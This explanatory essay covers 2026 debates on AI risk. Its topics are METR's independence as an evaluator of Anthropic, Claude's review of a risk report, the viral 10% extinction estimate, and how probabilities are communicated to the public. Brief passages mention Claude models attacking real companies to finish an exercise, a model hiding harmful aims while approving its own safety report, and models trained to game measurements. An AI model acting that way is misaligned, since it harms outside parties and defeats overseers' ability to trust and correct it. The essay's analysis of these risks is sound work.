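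Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust their judgment on every hard question. Readers could also tell which evaluators were doing good work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also doubts that "verifying" safety claims is the right goal for now, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. The pilot review was fairly transparent, since readers can follow most of its objections with Anthropic's public report beside them. The November study was less transparent, although METR had far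 more access.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access, and compared this to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering the title's question with a flat no and giving four reasons.

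Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges believes METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules for accountants who audit a company.

The second reason is size. METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of staff.

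The third is money. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges estimates that this use is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR but admits having no proof.

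Finally, Anthropic can take away whatever power METR has by ending its access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Anthropic and METR have since answered some of this. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its findings. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and the independence criterion rules out owning shares in the company. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR has also published its approach to risk assessment, including the rules on disclosing redactions that it applied in November.

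The new terms fix the veto and make size less of a problem for reviewing an argument, since six people with good access can examine a risk report thoroughly. But they can't monitor everything a large company does, so Gyges's objection still holds against the comparison with bank supervisors. Money is harder to assess. METR's *Updates* reports funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the RAND grant was part of that, it made up about a seventh, so METR could probably survive without it, but METR would have much more trouble evaluating models without access to them.

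The last objection remains unanswered. Anthropic chose METR, gives it access and can withdraw that access. Other companies also promised in a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but that promise doesn't give evaluators legal powers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, so it depends less on one group's judgment, but it chose them too.

METR's record since Gyges wrote is some evidence of independence. Within two months, it called one part of Anthropic's report far from adequate and, reviewing another part, found it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold it said it hadn't. If Gyges is right about the ties, they should weaken readers' trust in METR's praise much more than in its criticism. Suppose a friendly reviewer would criticise a sound report 5% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Criticism then multiplies the odds that the report is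 weak by eight, while approval multiplies the odds that it is sound by only about 1.6 (0.95/0.60). A reader who distrusts METR should therefore discount its best guess that the risk is low but still take its complaints about the evidence seriously.

This reasoning has a limit, because METR's staff and funders also have reasons to think AI is dangerous, so they may find criticism easier than the example assumes. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would cost little compared with $71 million, and readers would no longer have to rely on guesses about personal friendships.

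### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also included a review by Claude, about two pages long, in the August report. Claude's approval is very weak evidence of safety, because a well-behaved model would probably approve of a sound report and a model with something to hide would have even more reason to approve. Claude may also share blind spots with the models in the report, since Anthropic trained them in similar ways.

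Claude's objections are more useful because a reader can check them without having to trust Claude. One example is its concern about companies training models to do well on the companies' own measurements. Anthropic could get more out of this kind of review by asking Claude and other companies' models only for objections, and publishing all of them.

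## Telling the public and policymakers how large the risk is

Most people never read a risk report or a review of one, and get their idea of the danger from a sentence or two by a single researcher. In September 2026, a three-sentence post started weeks of argument about how large the risk is and whether researchers should put numbers on it.

### A post and its retellings

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with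 him and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Hubinger's claim changed as it spread. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low, which many other accounts left out. But the headline dropped "more than", and the summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's ten-year horizon to Coxon. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made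 the deadline about six years earlier. Shendruk (2026) made the same change in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, which criticised the number for sounding more scientific than it was. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies more than twice as much risk each year as a 10% chance over a decade.

Many researchers who replied to the viral post treated the number as familiar. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the worry common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. People who reply to a viral post are not a representative sample, so these replies show only that staff at several companies were willing to express this worry in public. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has called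 any such figure a wild guess and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some people outside the companies saw a blunder and others saw marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from its stock-market listing. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, still finds some truth in the marketing theory, because a company gains by presenting its technology as powerful and unstoppable. That theory fits some executives' statements better than Hubinger's, because he admitted that the company has no plan for its product's main danger, and advertisements rarely make such admissions.

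In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg, a security specialist at the company Trail of Bits, declined to predict the future and argued that better security practices were the more attainable place to start. One can agree with both him and Hubinger, because he was addressing this year's break-ins and Hubinger was addressing 2036.

Axios suggests that the 10% figure caused such alarm because people outside AI labs compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, while inside a lab it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure with a football team's chance of reaching the playoffs.

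Much of the public may already have been more pessimistic than Hubinger. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" usually means much more than 10%, though respondents weren't committing to much because the question gave no deadline. Three weeks after the posts, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so this doesn't show that opinion had moved. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals after 2023 and stayed at about 45% among conservatives. A researcher who states a number now is therefore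 addressing an audience that has begun to divide along political lines.

### Numbers for different events

Reporters set Hubinger's figure beside older ones, although most of those are estimates of something else. The table's figures for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, come from Axios, and Hubinger's earlier estimate comes from Wright. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, gave his own estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

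| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Hubinger, earlier | About 80% | "Existential risk from AI" | None given |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because people develop smarter-than-human AI | None given |

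Hubinger's latest figure is lower than most of the others, but that probably doesn't mean he sees less risk. "Existential risk" usually includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, so his two estimates can both be sincere and don't show that he changed his mind. Amodei's 25% could include many futures in which nobody dies.

The speakers also mean different things by their numbers. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. He told CNN that such figures are gut feelings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said only that the chance isn't zero, which Shendruk lists in a table as ">0%".

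Irving doesn't claim precision and uses 50% to convey that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved. But unresolved debates don't by themselves imply a 50% risk. Suppose three independent questions each have a 50% chance of a bad answer. If everyone dies only when all three answers are bad, the risk is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If one bad answer is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Readers need to know how the questions combine to interpret the 50%.

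### What readers hear in a word or a percentage

A researcher could avoid numbers and call extinction "a serious possibility", but readers may take that phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951, the office of the CIA analyst Sherman Kent used it to describe the chance of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year. When a State Department official asked what it meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official was startled, having assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

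In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed giving fixed meanings to a few terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent's scale works badly for extreme harms. It has no term for a 15% chance, and an analyst who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% would have to write that AI will "almost certainly not" kill everyone. Few people would describe a one-in-ten chance of their own death that way.

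Even professionals interpret probability terms differently when the terms aren't defined. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer describes a test in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the probability term. The officers broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but disagreed widely about most of the other terms.

Readers can misread terms such as "very unlikely" even when a report publishes a key defining them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. In 2009, the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probability each one conveyed. The readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the key. They did better when the sentence itself contained the numerical range. A later study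 by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries. A developer that calls a risk "very unlikely" should therefore print the range beside the words every time, rather than rely on a table of definitions in an appendix.

The wording of a probability also influences what people decide. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people interpreted both "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" as a probability of roughly 30%. But about nine in ten recommended a medical treatment that had "some possibility" of helping, while only about a third recommended one whose benefit was "quite uncertain". Two people who think extinction is equally likely may therefore leave audiences with opposite ideas about what to do if one calls it "a real possibility" and the other calls it "unlikely".

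Percentages also mislead people about how they were produced. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that people assume an expert's percentage came from a well-understood procedure because the percentages they usually see, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from one. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess, even an honest one. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the same complaint about Hubinger's figure and asks researchers to explain the dangers without numbers.

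### An hour at Harvard

Audiences respond to arguments as well as figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is one of the few studies to measure how much. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people were present, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after the event.

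Respondents' median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved in a larger step because respondents could choose only among seven ranges. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

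The audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group. Soares and Kestin wrote up the results of their own event, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. People who had just heard a case for danger may have felt some pressure to agree with it, even when answering anonymously.

The rise in confidence is more troubling than the rise in the estimates. Confidence rose most among the newcomers, after about an hour, on a question that specialists had debated for months without settling. An equally able sceptic might have lowered the same people's estimates and left them just as confident.

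### The case against publishing a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest argument against using these probabilities in policy. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. This requires a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to learn from. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither is much help in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

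A forecaster can also derive the probability from a theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. The risk from AI depends on technology and government, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Shendruk adds that averaging such answers only combines many baseless numbers into one.

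They also argue that a good track record wouldn't make the estimates trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With Brier scores, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better, so a track record couldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

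The figure of a trillion questions depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, because luck in which events happen then outweighs everything else. If they answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels and about 80,000 are enough. The two give identical answers except when the true probability is below 1%, so an organiser could keep only the 800 or so questions on such rare events. That is a large project but a possible one. The 800 events still wouldn't resemble extinction, so the missing reference class is the stronger objection.

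Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these forecasts to justify restrictions, though not to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. Governments have to justify restrictions to the people who would bear the burden, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models, and a respected researcher's estimate of 10% doesn't do that. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to go into AI research, and partly because a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in some circles.

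### Decisions imply a probability anyway

A government that refuses to discuss the size of the risk still acts as though it were above or below some level. Suppose a government values the lives of its 340 million citizens at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total, and is considering a $100 billion measure that would remove a tenth of the risk. By the earlier rule for adding safeguards, the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above $100 billion / (0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion), or about 0.03%. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of extinction risk were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. Either would justify the measure, so the eightfold disagreement doesn't affect this decision. If the measure cost $10 trillion, the break-even risk would be about 2.9%, and only the experts' median would justify it.

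This argument is a good reply to the complaint that the estimates vary too much to be useful, but it doesn't show that any of them is sound. The claim that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk is also a guess, and a badly designed measure could increase the risk. The same arithmetic would justify spending $100 billion to prevent an alien invasion if someone put the chance of one at 0.03% and claimed to know how to remove a tenth of that risk. A government still needs reasons, beyond the probability itself, to think the danger is real.

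Researchers who leave out the number are still making a judgment about the size of the risk. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to say so, but "serious" is Kent's word, and his colleagues could agree on it only because none of them knew what the others meant. A range of 1% to 30% is wide, but it rules out both 0.01% and 90%, while "serious" could mean any of these. Publishing a range is therefore a better response to the worry about false precision than going back to adjectives.

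Harford raises a problem that a range doesn't solve, which is that a forecast can get a number right without describing what will happen. He recalls a computer company whose planners forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand could have failed to warn them about laptops. Similarly, a legislator who hears "10%" learns nothing about how the disaster would happen or which law might prevent it.

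### A mathematician weighs the arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Timothy Gowers tries to judge the danger from the arguments instead of numerical estimates. Gowers, a Fields medallist with no special expertise in AI safety, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on the subject. Until recently he had worried more about climate change. He writes for people who have thought about AI even less than he has, and says he is too uncertain to recommend a position.

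Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments that come to mind first, the next contains the standard replies, the next the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025, his main argument was that AI would need wants in order to want to kill us, and he now places the arguments he used then in the bottom layer. A common reply is that a system can pursue a goal stubbornly whether or not it wants anything, as the Claude models did when they attacked real companies to finish an exercise. A sceptic can answer that finishing an assigned exercise is very different from seeking power.

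Unlike a percentage, this lets a newcomer check each step without having to trust Gowers. It also makes it easy to recognise someone who has never gone past the bottom layer. But the layers don't show where to stop, and the last argument a person read can easily feel like the winning one. They also don't let a policymaker compare the danger with others. Gowers himself needs a number to explain why the work could be worthwhile, and points out that lowering the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

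### A statement that people can use

Hubinger's sentence named an event and a deadline and was clearly a personal view, which makes it better than most public estimates. A reader still has to work out what "over 10% in a decade" means for any given year. If the risk is constant, 10% over ten years comes to

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so a steady risk of this size would roughly double an average American's chance of dying in a given year.

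Few worried researchers think the risk is constant, though, and Hubinger called the present risk low. If the risk doubled every year and totaled 10% over the decade, it would be about 0.01% in the first year and 5% in the tenth. Someone who holds this view would expect the next few years to pass without a catastrophe, and could fairly say so in advance.

"Over 10%" also leaves the top end open, since it fits both 11% and 90%. An invented researcher with a similar view might write:

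> My personal guess is about a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. No data or tested model produces that number, and some well-informed colleagues would say less than 1%. After another year of study, I could imagine answering anything from 3% to 30%. I worry because companies are automating AI research, and nobody knows how to check the aims of a system more capable than its testers. I put the risk from the models on sale today below 0.1%. My estimate is 4% if governments agree on limits by 2029 and enforce them, which I give a one-in-five chance, and 14% if they don't. I think most of that difference would come from the limits themselves. I give a one-in-three chance that, by the end of 2028, outside testers will be able to find harmful aims that researchers have deliberately hidden in the best models. If they can, I will lower my estimate to 6%, and if they can't, I will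 raise it to 15%.

Readers can check that the numbers agree, because the weighted average is 12% for both the two policy cases (0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 14%) and the two test results (1/3 × 6% + 2/3 × 15%). The range describes how far the researcher's own opinion might move. Sceptics can hold the researcher to the promise about 2028 long before 2036.

A journalist will quote at most one sentence of a researcher's explanation, and Valentine warns that careful explanations are rarely quoted intact. Valentine considers using a vague phrase, quoting a survey median or declining to give a figure, but each of these hides what the researcher thinks. Researchers are safer putting "my personal guess", the event and the deadline in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who quotes the number has to cut them out deliberately.

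Legislators need the second paragraph more than the first because the gap between 4% and 14% is the researcher's claim about what a law could achieve. They can ask which limits would make that much difference and who would enforce them.
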